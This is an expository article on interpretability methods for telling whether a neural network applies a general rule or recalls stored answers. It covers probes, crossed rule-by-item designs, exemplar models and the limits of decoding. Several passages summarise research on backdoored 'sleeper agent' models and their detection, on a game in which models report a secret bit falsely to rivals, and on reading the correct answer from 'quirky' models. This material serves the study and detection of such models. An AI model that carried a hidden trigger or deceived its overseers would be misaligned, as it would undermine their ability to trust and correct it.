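# Separating a model's representation of a task rule from its judgements about individual inputs

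## What a rule, an item and a remembered answer are

A neural network that sorts inputs into classes can reach a correct label by applying a general condition to the input, by retrieving a label that training stored for that particular input, or by guessing. These often look alike from outside, so researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, try to tell them apart by examining internal activity. But an internal signal that predicts the labels can also be ambiguous, because it might carry the general condition, the property that the condition concerns, or just the label. Psychologists met a version of this problem decades ago in people who learned to sort shapes and drawings, and they supplied several of the experimental designs. Most of the current evidence comes from language models, the networks behind chatbots, which predict text one piece at a time.

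### Coloured objects and two rules

This section defines its terms using a small invented world of objects. Each object is red or blue, round or square, and has a name and a size. The name and size don't affect the correct label, but they make every object distinct, so a collection of 200 can include fifty different red squares. A model reads a description of an object and answers "accept" or "reject".

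A *rule* is a general condition that fixes the correct label for every input in a domain, including inputs the model has never seen. The colour rule is "accept if red" and the shape rule is "accept if round". An *item* is one input that the model has to judge, regardless of wording, so "Tavo is a small red square" and "Tavo, a square, is small and red" present the same item. The *verdict* is the label, correct or not, that the model gives an item under the rule in force. The *rule cue* is whatever indicates to the model which rule is in force, such as an instruction or a few labelled examples.

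The correct labels look like this:

| Object | Colour rule (accept if red) | Shape rule (accept if round) |
|---|---|---|
| Red round | accept | accept |
| Red square | accept | reject |
| Blue round | reject | accept |
| Blue square | reject | reject |

The two rules give different labels to red squares and blue rounds, so these are called *conflict items*. The rules agree on red rounds and blue squares, so a model can apply the wrong rule to them and still be right every time. Suppose a model is asked to apply the colour rule but judges by shape instead. If there are fifty objects of each type, it scores 50 per cent and the mistake is obvious. If red rounds and blue squares make up nine tenths of the collection, it scores 90 per cent and seems to be applying the colour rule with occasional errors.

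### Why a perfect score leaves the question open

Conflict items show which of two rules fits a model's verdicts, but not that the model is applying any rule. Suppose two models have trained on the same 200 objects, labelled by the colour rule, and both score 200 out of 200 on them. One has learned to check the colour. The other has in effect memorised a list of objects and their labels, such as "Tavo, accept" and "Brill, reject". Each entry is a *remembered answer*, a label stored for a particular item and retrieved without applying the rule. Rewording the descriptions does not distinguish the two models if the list goes by the object's name.

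The next object, number 201, is a blue square called Orsk. The colour-checking model rejects it. The second model's list has no entry for Orsk, so its answer depends on its default behaviour. The distinction matters in practice because a signal that carries the rule, unlike a set of stored answers, should extend to new inputs.

Networks have enough capacity to store such lists. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that standard image networks trained with random labels in place of the true ones reached zero error on the training images but did no better than chance on test images. They also reached zero training error when the images were replaced with random pixels. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) compares independently trained networks that have all memorised the same random labels. These networks agree on the training examples but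 differ substantially on unseen inputs, so two networks with identical lists need not handle object 201 in the same way.

Random labels are an extreme case. The 2016 experiments also showed that networks can pick up the real signal left in noisy data while fitting the noise by brute force. One model can therefore hold both a rule and a list of exceptions. It may be a mistake to ask which of the two the model has, and it is better to ask what produced a given verdict.

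When the rule is fully known, the share that memory contributes can be measured. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) scores language models by how well they compress word sequences from a known grammar. A naive model scores 0 bits, and a model with complete knowledge of the grammar would score −14.51 bits. Knowledge of the grammar alone cannot lower the score further, so if training sequences score below −14.51 bits, the model must also have learned which combinations occurred in training. A growing gap between training and held-out sequences then indicates that memorisation is taking over. The method requires the experimenter to know the generating process completely, which is not possible with ordinary text.

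For everyday knowledge the separation is looser. *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) measures how strongly language models predict "fast" after "airplanes are" as a test of memorisation, after "red airplanes are" as a test of generalisation, and after phrases about the condition of the engines as a test of flexibility. It covers 199 pairs of category and feature, tested on models from two open families, Pythia and OLMo 3. A phrase like "with strong engines" ought to make a model predict "fast" more strongly than the bare statement does. It did so for 81.9 per cent of pairs in the smallest Pythia model, but for only 51.3 per cent in one about 500 times larger, which is close to chance. Mun and colleagues suspect that larger models have memorised the bare statement more firmly. In a small model that they trained from scratch, verbatim repetition did reduce flexible use of the knowledge. However,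 "airplanes are fast" tolerates exceptions, so it is a generalisation and not a rule in the strict sense above, and how strongly a model predicts a word is quite different from a verdict.

### Rules and similarity to remembered examples

A third possibility, besides applying a rule or looking up a list, is to judge a new thing by its resemblance to remembered ones. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that people classify by retrieving stored examples, or exemplars, without separately using a summary of the category. In their model, the chance of putting an item in a category equals its summed similarity to the stored members of that category, divided by its summed similarity to everything stored. Robert Nosofsky developed the idea in 1986 into the generalised context model, which places items in a space where similarity falls off with distance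 and attention stretches some dimensions and shrinks others. Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, describe a rule as a strict match between the item and a more abstract condition, whereas similarity allows a partial match to something as specific as the item itself. They use "memory bank" for a store that requires a strict match to fully specific entries. A memory bank, such as the list of 200 labels, does not generalise to new items.

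The coloured objects show how close the exemplar account can come to a rule. In Medin and Schaffer's model, similarities on separate dimensions multiply. Let *c* be the similarity of red to blue and *f* that of round to square, each between 0 and 1. Store one object of each type with its colour-rule label, and then present a red square:

P(accept) = (1 + *f*) / (1 + *f* + *c* + *cf*) = 1 / (1 + *c*)

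The model's answer depends on colour alone, even though the model never represents the condition "accept if red". When both similarities are 0.3, a value from one of Medin and Schaffer's illustrations, it accepts the red square 77 per cent of the time.

Now take the red square out of the store and present it as new. It resembles the red round, which has the label "accept", but it also resembles the blue square, which has the label "reject":

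P(accept) = *f* / (*f* + *c* + *cf*)

At 0.3 this comes to 43 per cent, so the exemplar model is more likely than not to reject an object that the colour rule accepts. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) uses missing combinations of this kind to test artificial learners. The 43 per cent figure depends on attention, however. If the learner attends mostly to colour, so that red and blue seem very different (*c* = 0.05) and round and square nearly the same (*f* = 0.9), it rises to 90 per cent. An exemplar system that attends to the right feature therefore generalises to new objects much as a rule does.

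Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, went further and treated both modes as special cases of one Bayesian account of learning, while allowing that the distinction may still be useful for describing the algorithm. Hahn and Chater keep the distinction but don't base it on the pattern of answers, since different processes can classify everything identically. For them, a system follows a rule only if a representation of the rule causally affects what the system does. A motorist who stops at a red light because she knows the regulation meets this standard, while planets don't, because they conform to Newton's laws without representing them. By this standard, they held, ordinary neural networks neither apply rules nor compute similarity, because they don't match the input against any stored representation. That was a judgement about network architecture in 1998. Determining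 whether a particular language model contains something that works as a representation of its rule requires experiments that examine the model's internals.

### Hidden states, probes and the limits of a single rule

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position it holds a *hidden state*, which is a vector (a long list of numbers). The next layer adds to this vector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this arithmetic in detail. For the coloured objects, a natural choice is the hidden state at the last token of the description, because the model has by then processed the name, size, colour and shape.

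A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts some property from hidden states. The usual kind is linear:

*ŷ* = *g*(*Wh* + *b*)

Here *h* is the hidden state, *W* and *b* are numbers that the probe learns, and *g* turns the result into a prediction. To probe for redness, a researcher runs the descriptions through the model, records *h* for each, labels it "red" or "not red", fits the probe on some of the objects and scores it on the others. Fitting the probe does not change the model. A high score means that redness is decodable from the hidden state, provided that the probe has not memorised its labels. A measure called selectivity helps to check for memorisation.

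In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) points out that decoding a property with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it, because the researcher trains the probe separately from the model and without reference to the model's own task. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), probes can succeed on activity that has no causal connection to the output. For example, the model with the list of 200 labels bases its verdict on Tavo's name, but it has also read the word "red" in the description, and its hidden state may well register the colour. A redness probe could then score as high on this model as on the one that checks the colour.

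While only the colour rule is in force, a probe for the property "red" is indistinguishable from a probe for the verdict "accept". If 1 means yes and 0 means no, the answers to "Is it red?" down the object table, from red round to blue square, are 1, 1, 0, 0. The answers to "Is the verdict accept?" are the same. Training a probe uses only hidden states and labels, and both are identical here, so the two probes are the same probe. More objects, a different layer or a more powerful classifier cannot separate them. In information-theoretic terms, which Belinkov also uses, a probe estimates how much information the hidden state carries about a variable, and here the two sets of labels define only one variable. The remembered answers of the model with the list are also 1, 1, 0, 0.

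A probe cannot learn to detect the rule itself either, because the label for "Is the colour rule in force?" is 1 for every object, and a probe can only learn to detect something that varies.

Redness and the model's verdict differ on the objects it gets wrong, but those objects are an unreliable way to tell the two apart. A model with 97 per cent accuracy on 200 objects gets only six wrong, too few to score a probe with any confidence. It may also have got them wrong because it misread the colour, in which case its internal record of "red" is wrong too.

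Probes for truth have run into the same problem. Levinstein and Herrmann, whose work is discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), examined probes meant to detect whether a language model represents a statement as true. The probes did poorly on negated statements, even after training on all the positive counterparts and on other negated examples. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in the training sets but not elsewhere. *Representation in large language models* replies that such a probe still shows that the hidden state carries indirect information about truth. That is a fair reply if the question is whether any information is present, but it does not help with the coloured objects, where we need to know which of several perfectly correlated things the signal carries.

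Success on new inputs rules out some explanations, though fewer than one would like. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the text. MacDiarmid's team took the average difference between hidden states for a few contrasting pairs of prompts, such as a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one prompt and "no" in the other. The resulting direction picked out triggered inputs with a score above 99 per cent, on a scale where 50 is chance, even though neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appeared in those pairs. Remembered answers to the fitting prompts could not have produced that score. But MacDiarmid's team also argued that triggered and untriggered hidden states lie so far apart that many directions would separate them,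 so the result does not establish what this particular direction represents.

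## Listing what a signal could be and what each possibility predicts

A probe trained while only the colour rule is in force could be detecting either redness or the verdict "accept". A second rule can distinguish these explanations, provided the researcher has worked out beforehand what each one predicts. The first step of a study is therefore to list everything the signal could be.

### Six readings and their predictions

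Activity that correlates with the model's verdicts on the coloured objects might represent the verdict itself, or only the output token, meaning the word the model is about to produce. It might represent the property the rule depends on, here redness, or a remembered answer such as "Tavo, accept". It might also be unrelated to the object and represent which rule is in force, or only the wording of the rule cue.

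To separate these, the researcher trains a probe on the model's verdicts under the colour rule, then gives the model the shape rule and scores the same probe, without retraining, against the shape rule's labels. The table assumes that the model applies both rules without error, that all four types of object are equally common, and that the answer words stay the same.

| What the signal carries | Score on conflict items | Score on items where the rules agree |
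|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 100% | 100% |
| Output token | 100% | 100% |
| Colour | 0% | 100% |
| Remembered colour-rule answer, seen object | 0% | 100% |
| Remembered colour-rule answer, new object | 50% | 50% |
| Which rule is in force | 50% | 50% |
| Wording of the rule cue | 50% | 50% |

Under the shape rule, the model rejects a red square, so a verdict signal reads "reject", which is the correct shape label. The model accepts a blue round item, so the signal reads "accept", which is also correct, and the probe scores 100 per cent. If the model got only 90 per cent of the conflict items right, a perfect verdict probe would score 90 per cent.

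A colour signal doesn't change with the instruction, so the probe still reads "accept" for the red square, which is now wrong. It is also wrong about every blue round, so it scores 0. That score implies that the probe is reading a reliable signal for something other than whether to accept, because a probe with no signal to read would score about 50.

A remembered colour-rule answer also scores 0 on objects the model has stored, because the model retrieves "Tavo, accept" whichever rule the instruction names. For a new object, the model has no stored answer to retrieve. The probe would then be right half the time, whether its output is random or always the same label, since half the conflict items are accepts under the shape rule. A colour signal would still score 0 on new objects, so testing on them can distinguish it from a remembered answer.

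A cue signal has the same value for every object under the shape rule, so the probe gives them all the same label and gets half right. The probe would normally do no better in training, because the cue doesn't vary there either. But the signal can mislead a researcher who pools data from several rules with different acceptance rates. If the model accepts 80 per cent of objects under one rule and 20 per cent under another, a probe can correctly predict 80 per cent of its verdicts from the cue alone.

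Some rows of the table are identical, and adding more conflict items won't separate them. To distinguish the verdict from the output token, an experimenter has to change the answer words, for instance by having the model write "reject" for objects that satisfy the rule. Separating the rule from its wording requires several phrasings of the same rule.

Real scores usually fall between these values. A linear probe combines whatever features improve its predictions, so it may use both colour and the verdict, which push its output in opposite directions on conflict items. It could then score close to 50 per cent, as a cue signal would. The last column distinguishes this mixture from a cue signal, because only the mixture scores well on items where the rules agree. If the training set consisted mostly of red rounds and blue squares, the probe could have learned roundness instead, and would then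 score 100 per cent under the shape rule without detecting the verdict.

### Decoded, generalising, used

Whether a probe's score is enough evidence depends on the claim. The weakest claim is that a probe can decode the information from hidden states like the ones it trained on. A stronger claim is that the signal generalises, meaning that the same probe still works after the input changes in a way that should change the answer. The strongest claim is that the model uses the information, and testing this requires changing the signal and observing the model's behaviour.

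In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) define versions of all three, which they call weak decodability, strong decodability and steerability. They studied a robot-control network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. They trained a linear probe to predict how much of a task remained, and it did so with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Then they changed one noun in the instruction, such as "pear" to "apple", and kept the images the same. The probe's output hardly changed, even though a robot moving a pear makes no progress with an apple. The output probably depended on the images rather than the instruction, much as a colour signal stays the same when the rule changes.

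Bhardwaj and colleagues next trained a probe at a deeper layer with the altered instructions included, all labelled as no progress. This probe did respond to the change of noun, but its R² on ordinary recordings fell to 0.33. The result falls short of their own definition of strong decodability, which requires a probe to generalise without retraining. A probe could also fit those labels by detecting a mismatch between instruction and movement. The researchers also pushed the network's first-layer activity in the direction of more progress. Probes at later layers showed no change, and the robot's actions did not become more like those from later in the task. They conclude that progress is not steerable, but they took the direction from a first-layer probe, like the one that had ignored the instruction, so they did not test whether the deeper signal can be steered.

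A negative result of this kind can depend on where the researcher intervenes. *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested six language models on counting repeated items. A linear probe could read the running count at the final token at every depth tested, but editing the count there left the answer unchanged almost everywhere. In three of the six models, shifting the count at the positions of the items instead changed the answer.

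A model can also use information that is hard to decode. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines a vision model that counts objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activity of the tokens that correspond to objects flipped the model's prediction, even though probes recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from those tokens, but replacing their activity had no effect on the prediction.

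### The case for and against inferring representation from decoding

Neuroscientists had already debated how much decoding shows about what the brain represents. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticise the "decoder's dictum", the inference that if a classifier can decode information from a pattern of brain activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They use "representation" to mean an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information.

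They first reconstruct a reasonable case for the dictum. If a classifier can tell two experimental conditions apart from brain activity, the activity must contain information about them. If the brain stores information in patterns across many neurons, some procedure must be able to read it out. Many researchers also hold that a state represents whatever reliably causes it, provided the information is in a format the brain can use. A linear classifier takes a weighted sum of its inputs, which is roughly what a single downstream neuron could do. So if a linear classifier succeeds, the information is presumably in a format the brain can use.

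Ritchie and colleagues reject that last step. A linear classifier may be simple enough for a brain to implement and still be "informationally greedy", meaning it exploits any difference between the conditions, including differences the brain never uses. Their main example is the primary visual cortex, V1, where columns of cells respond to the orientation of lines. Classifiers can decode orientation from brain scans of V1, but each measured volume is coarser than the columns, so the classifier cannot simply be using the column pattern. It may be using slight unevenness in how the scan samples the columns, a bias in V1's map of the visual field, or responses to the edges of the stimulus. So even when a brain region is known to represent a property, a classifier may decode that property from something other than the region's representation of it.

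High decoding accuracy is an unreliable guide to which regions represent a feature most strongly. One study decoded motion with 86 per cent accuracy from V1 and 65 per cent from V5/MT+, although most cells in V5/MT+ encode the direction of motion and fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to it. Poor decoding is also unreliable evidence that a region doesn't represent a feature. In part of the macaque brain, scans did not reveal the identity of a face, but recordings from single cells showed that the region represents it strongly.

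A better reply is to require that the decoded signal predict behaviour. In a shape-discrimination task, shape category could be decoded from two visual areas, but decoding was better on correct trials in only one of them. Ritchie and colleagues accept this as useful but insufficient evidence, because a region can carry information that the brain doesn't use but that correlates with information it does use. They would prefer a model of how the arrangement of activity patterns produces behaviour. For example, people respond faster to items that lie further from a classifier's decision boundary, as a standard theory of perceptual decisions predicts.

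In language models, the problem of coarse measurement largely disappears, because a researcher can record every number in a hidden state exactly. The argument from format is also stronger, because a model's layers do take weighted sums of the hidden state. But a probe can still use any information that improves its accuracy, and each hidden state gives it thousands of numbers to draw on. Information that is available to the next layer may also go unused. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites work by Elazar and colleagues (2021), who removed the information that a probe had identified and measured how the model's behaviour changed. They found that probe accuracy did not reliably indicate how much the information mattered to the task.

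Part of the dispute is over the word "represent". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) calls information "represented" if it can be decoded at all, and treats whether it is used as a separate question. Ritchie and colleagues' definition requires that the information be used. A statement that a model "represents the colour rule" can therefore mean only that the rule can be decoded from the model, or that the model uses the rule, depending on the paper.

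### Choosing rules worth testing

The predictions in the table differ only because the colour and shape rules disagree about some objects. If two rules agree on every available item, no number of those items can separate them. For example, a learner could turn "The zebra can swim" into a question by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules give the same result here, but for "The zebra that has slept can swim", only the second produces "Can the zebra that has slept swim?" *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports on 79 language models trained on sentences for which both rules give identical outputs. All of them learned those sentences perfectly, but on new sentences that distinguish the rules, they split into two clusters, one for each rule.

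No finite set of items excludes every rival rule. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, point out that a model which seems to check for the word "lizard" might be checking for either "lizard" or "zyrpluk", a made-up word that nobody would think to test. In practice, a researcher has to pick the rivals that a model could plausibly have learned and choose items that distinguish between them. For a rule about the word "dog", one such item contains "DOG", which tests whether the rule ignores capital letters.

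A rule can also be a poor choice because a model can get its answers by a shortcut. Dai and Fan address this in a set of tasks where a model reads a row of digits, applies a stated rule to it, and reports how many times a target digit occurs in the result. The transformed row never appears in the text. They require the answer to be *global*, meaning that it depends on the whole transformed row, and *non-invariant*, meaning that applying the rule changes the answer.

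Suppose the target is 3 and the row is 0 3 3 0 0 0 3 0 0. Reversing the row would be a bad rule because a model could find any one cell of the reversed row with a single look-up in the original, and the number of 3s would stay at three. A better rule extends every run of 3s by one cell at each end, which gives 3 3 3 3 0 3 3 3 0 and raises the count to seven. But a model could still get seven without constructing the new row, by counting the original 3s and adding two for each run (3 + 2 × 2 = 7). Dai and Fan acknowledge that their requirements don't rule out such formulas. A correct answer is evidence that the model computed what the rule demands, but not evidence of how it did so.

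The colour rule fails the global requirement because one word of the description determines the label. This is unavoidable for a simple classification rule, and applying the colour rule correctly means checking the colour. The concern is that a model could just look for the string "red". Descriptions such as "crimson" or "not red, but blue" make that shortcut fail without changing the rule.

### Asking the model for its rule

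A more direct approach is to ask the model what rule it is applying. Its answer is separate evidence from its classifications, because a model can classify by a rule that it can't state. Sherburn and colleagues built a dataset called ArticulateRules, with simple rules such as "contains a digit" applied to short strings of words. After further training, GPT-3 classified with over 90 per cent accuracy on ten of the rules, including on inputs altered to mislead it. It stated none of the ten correctly when asked to describe them in its own words. After training on correct explanations of other rules, it still never stated seven of the ten correctly. GPT-4, which saw only labelled examples in its prompt, did much better and correctly stated the three rules it classified best about 72 per cent of the time.

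A model can also state the rule correctly by guessing. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, a 2026 blog post, describes models trained on a task whose unstated step was to add two numbers from a table. The trained models often described the rule correctly, but they had guessed it about as often before training.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used random rules, which are much harder to guess. They trained a language model to choose products for fictitious characters, each with randomly generated weights on features such as price and noise. Early in training, the model's choices already followed the intended weights closely, with a correlation of 0.82, but the weights it reported correlated with its own choices at only 0.25. With more training on choices alone, these figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83, so the reports became accurate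 well after the choices did. In models with accurate reports, the parts of the network that mattered for choosing also overlapped more with those that mattered for reporting, which is some evidence that the reports and the choices share a cause.

Training can also push a model's behaviour and its description of that behaviour in opposite directions. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained a model to leave five ingredients out of its recipes. The share of dishes for which it avoided all five rose from 4 to about 90 per cent, yet when asked to name what it avoided, it listed even fewer of the five than before. The model did much better when asked which ingredients it would use in a particular dish, predicting its own avoidance with 87.8 per cent accuracy. The best probe of its hidden states reached 83.8 per cent, only 6.4 points better than a predictor that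 used only how often the model avoided each ingredient.

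## Crossing rules with items so that one input gets two labels

To score a probe on conflict items, a researcher must have the model judge the same red square by colour in one prompt and by shape in another. In a *crossed design*, the model judges every item under every rule. Crossing the 200 coloured objects with the two rules gives 400 prompts, in pairs that share an object and differ only in the rule cue.

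### Building the design

The rules have to disagree often enough, and in both directions. Suppose the second rule were "accept if red and round" instead of "accept if round". It would disagree with the colour rule only about red squares, and it would reject all of them. A probe that always read "reject" would then score 100 per cent on the conflict items under that rule. Conflict items can also be scarce in ready-made data. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) used records of AI agents at work, each with one human label under a strict safety standard and another under a lenient one. The two labels differ for only about a tenth of the records, so they drew a sample in which the labels differ for half.

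The researcher then presents every item under every rule without changing the item's description. Most language models process text from left to right, so the hidden states within a description cannot depend on anything that comes after it. If the instruction follows the description, those hidden states are identical under every rule, and the rule can only affect hidden states at later tokens. If the instruction comes first, the rule can also affect the hidden states within the description.

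Balancing the labels within each rule stops the cue from predicting the verdict. With fifty objects of each type, each rule has 100 accepts and 100 rejects, and the conflict items are also split evenly between accepts and rejects.

The answer words also have to vary. For instance, "accept" and "reject" can swap meanings in half of the prompts. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, goes further with a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally but report the opposite to a rival. Each prompt uses two newly drawn letters for the two values, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so no letter consistently stands for either value.

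Balanced labels don't guarantee balanced behaviour. Two of Jayabahu's models each gave rivals the same value whatever the bit was. That value is false for half of the bits, so the models seemed to deceive rivals about half the time. For this reason, it is worth checking a model's accuracy separately for each rule and each correct label.

Finally, the researcher writes each rule cue in several ways, pairs every wording with all four object types, and keeps some wordings back for testing.

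The researcher can then run a *cross-rule test*, training a probe under one rule and scoring it on conflict items under the other. Repeating the test with the rules swapped takes little extra work and checks whether one of the rules is a special case.

Freezing the probe between the two rules matters because a refitted probe may follow a different label. Jayabahu tested 15 wordings of an instruction to lie to rivals on Llama-3.1-8B, and trained probes to read the secret bit from prompts with allies. The scores are AUROCs, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 0 is a perfectly backwards ranking. A probe trained on one wording and then frozen scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival prompts with the other 14. When Jayabahu refitted the probe for each wording, the scores ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. For one wording, both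 probes were perfect on allies, but on the same rival prompts the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted one scored 0.080. The truth and the prescribed answer coincide for allies, so the training data didn't determine which of them a probe would follow. Without the frozen probe, it would have been easy to attribute the spread to changes inside the model.

A frozen probe can also fail because the model uses a different direction for the new task. In another of Jayabahu's comparisons, a frozen probe fell to 0.282 on a related task where a refitted one reached 1.000. Reporting both scores is safer than reporting only one.

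### Splitting the hidden state into parts

A crossed design lets us divide each hidden state into four parts. Let *h*(*r*, *i*) be the hidden state at the last token of the prompt when the model judges item *i* under rule *r*:

*h*(*r*, *i*) = *μ* + *α*(*r*) + *β*(*i*) + *γ*(*r*, *i*)

Here *μ* is the mean of all 400 hidden states. The rule effect *α*(*r*) is the mean under rule *r* minus *μ*. It contains whatever is the same for every object under that rule, including traces of the instruction's wording. The item effect *β*(*i*) is the mean for one object across both rules minus *μ*. It contains the object's colour, shape and name, and any answer the model recalls regardless of the rule. The interaction *γ*(*r*, *i*) is the remainder, which is the part of the rule's effect specific to that object.

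The correct verdict can be divided in the same way. Write +1 for "accept" and −1 for "reject":

| Object | Colour rule | Shape rule | Item effect | Interaction, colour rule | Interaction, shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red round | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Red square | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Blue round | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Blue square | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The mean and the rule effect are both zero because the labels are balanced. On items where the rules agree, the verdict is entirely an item effect, so a fixed property of the item predicts it perfectly. On conflict items, the verdict is entirely an interaction between rule and item, which is why the cross-rule test counts only those items.

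If one rule reverses the other, every object is a conflict item. Take the rules "accept if red" and "accept if blue", and let *R* be 1 when the rule is "accept if blue" and *C* be 1 when the object is red. The correct verdict is "accept" when exactly one of *R* and *C* is 1, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) relation. No weighted sum of *R* and *C* can separate accepts from rejects. Suppose that *b* + *uR* + *wC* were positive for accepts and negative for rejects. Adding the two accept cases gives 2*b* + *u* + *w* > 0, but adding the two reject cases gives 2*b* + *u* + *w* < 0, which is a contradiction.

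A linear probe trained on both rules together therefore can't find the verdict by adding a colour signal to a cue signal. If it succeeds on new objects, the hidden state must already contain some combination of the two. Jayabahu used this test in a version of the game where the model had to infer the bit. The prompt gave the lengths of two queues and a rule such as "the bit is 1 if P is holding fewer than Q", and other prompts reversed the rule. In Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained on allies and rivals together stayed at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000. When the prompt stated the bit, a probe could read it by layer 4. The delay is evidence that the model computed the combination rather than copying it from the prompt.

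An interaction between rule and item may reflect something other than the model's judgement, though. If the instruction "judge by colour" only makes the model represent colour more strongly, the colour signal is stronger under that rule than under the other, and the decomposition counts that difference as interaction too.

### Ways of cueing the rule

A written instruction is the most convenient cue, because a capable model can follow a rule it has never trained on. A persona's name works only after training has linked it to a rule, but it has the advantage of containing no information about colour or shape.

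With labelled examples, the model has to infer the rule. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) studies this with number sequences that follow one of two rules. It trains a separate probe at each of 16 positions to tell which rule produced the sequence, and finds the rule harder to decode at early positions. This is expected if evidence accumulates, because the starting numbers are compatible with either rule.

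Examples often come with a rule name, so a model may be using the name's meaning as well as the examples. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) separates the names from the examples in tests of models on 41 Facebook content policies. In one condition, the model sees five labelled examples with readable policy names, and in another it sees the same five with arbitrary identifiers. A difference between the conditions would have to come from what the names mean.

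Feedback is the least explicit cue, because no single word identifies the rule. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people sort cards by colour, shape or number and hear only whether each choice was right. With the coloured objects, "correct" after accepting a red square means that the colour rule applies, while "correct" after accepting a round blue object means that the shape rule does. Feedback on a round red one is uninformative, because both rules accept it. However, the model needs several trials to find the rule, and until then its hidden states may not represent one.

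A probe for the current rule will almost certainly succeed when the prompt contains an explicit cue. The word "colour" appears in every prompt for one rule and no prompt for the other, and the model can carry that information forward to any later token. The probe would do equally well on a model that encoded the instruction but didn't use it to answer.

Testing the probe on wordings it was not trained on removes part of this problem, since the probe can no longer rely on particular words. Jayabahu trained probes to tell honest instructions from deceptive ones, using a fixed response that stated no value and so could not be a lie. The probes scored between 0.989 and 1.000 when training and test prompts shared wordings, and between 0.66 and 0.95 when Jayabahu held out both the wordings and the individual rounds of the game. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly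 looks for layers where a rule probe transfers to a new vocabulary while a probe for individual tokens does poorly.

Even a probe that passes may be detecting what the instruction means rather than the rule the model is applying. The natural test is to look at prompts where the model disobeyed, but these can be rare. In Jayabahu's data, only two of five held-out wordings produced at least 25 obedient and 25 disobedient answers to rivals. On those two wordings, probes for the instruction scored 0.607 and 0.080 at ranking obedience, which doesn't support calling them probes for the rule in use.

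### Quirky language models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, ran an early crossed experiment of this kind on language models. They wanted to recover the correct answer from a model whose output is wrong. They built 12 datasets of two-choice questions, each with two sets of labels. Prompts that name "Alice" call for the correct answer, while prompts that name "Bob" call for an answer by a different rule, chosen to produce plausible mistakes. For example, Bob judges whether a city is in the Northern hemisphere by checking whether its longitude is above zero, and he accepts a sum as right if it is the true sum with its first digit raised by one.

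Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight models, of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each dataset separately, producing 96 "quirky" models that answer by either rule depending on the name. They then trained linear probes on Alice's prompts to predict her labels, and applied them to Bob's prompts. To see which persona a probe followed, they scored it only on questions where the two disagree. An AUROC of 1 means the probe ranks the answers as Alice would, and 0 means it ranks them as Bob would.

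The result depended on the layer. Early layers gave little signal. In the middle layers, probes trained on Alice's prompts mostly still followed Alice on Bob's prompts, although the model's output followed Bob. In later layers, the probes became less predictable and sometimes followed the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe's improvement over chance, on the kind of prompt it was trained on, reached at least 95 per cent of its maximum across layers. This criterion requires no labels from Bob's prompts.

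They summarised the results as the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the final-layer score of a probe trained on the correct labels in Alice's prompts, and the floor is the final-layer score of a probe trained on Bob's labels in his own prompts. The best method, which used each question with both possible answers appended, recovered 89 per cent of the gap between floor and ceiling. In a harder test, the probes were trained on Alice's easy questions and scored on Bob's hard ones. The same method recovered 75 per cent of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

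These averages include two datasets where the design didn't work well. On questions about capital cities and book authors, the floor and ceiling nearly coincided, and the recovered share took meaningless values such as −2.76. The models had trouble learning Bob's mistakes on both. Disagreement in the authors dataset is also one-sided, because Bob accepts any author with the right first name and so never rejects an answer that Alice accepts. AUROC on the disagreements is therefore undefined.

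Mallen and colleagues also scored ten million probes with random weights, flipping the sign of any that did worse than chance on Alice's easy questions. Fairly good scores on Bob's hard questions were somewhat common, so a single direction that happens to transfer is weak evidence that the model has a dedicated signal for truth. The consistency of the trained probes across models and datasets is stronger evidence.

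The middle-layer signal fits the colour row of the prediction table. It carries a property of the question, such as whether the sum is right, and does not change when the name does. If it carried the verdict, it would have matched Bob's in his prompts, as some late-layer signals did. It doesn't carry the rule in force either, since that would be the same for every question in Bob's prompts. It is also unlikely to be a label stored during fine-tuning, because the test questions were not in the fine-tuning set. For hemispheres and authors, however, the model may have memorised the property itself before fine-tuning, so the arithmetic datasets are better evidence of a computed property.

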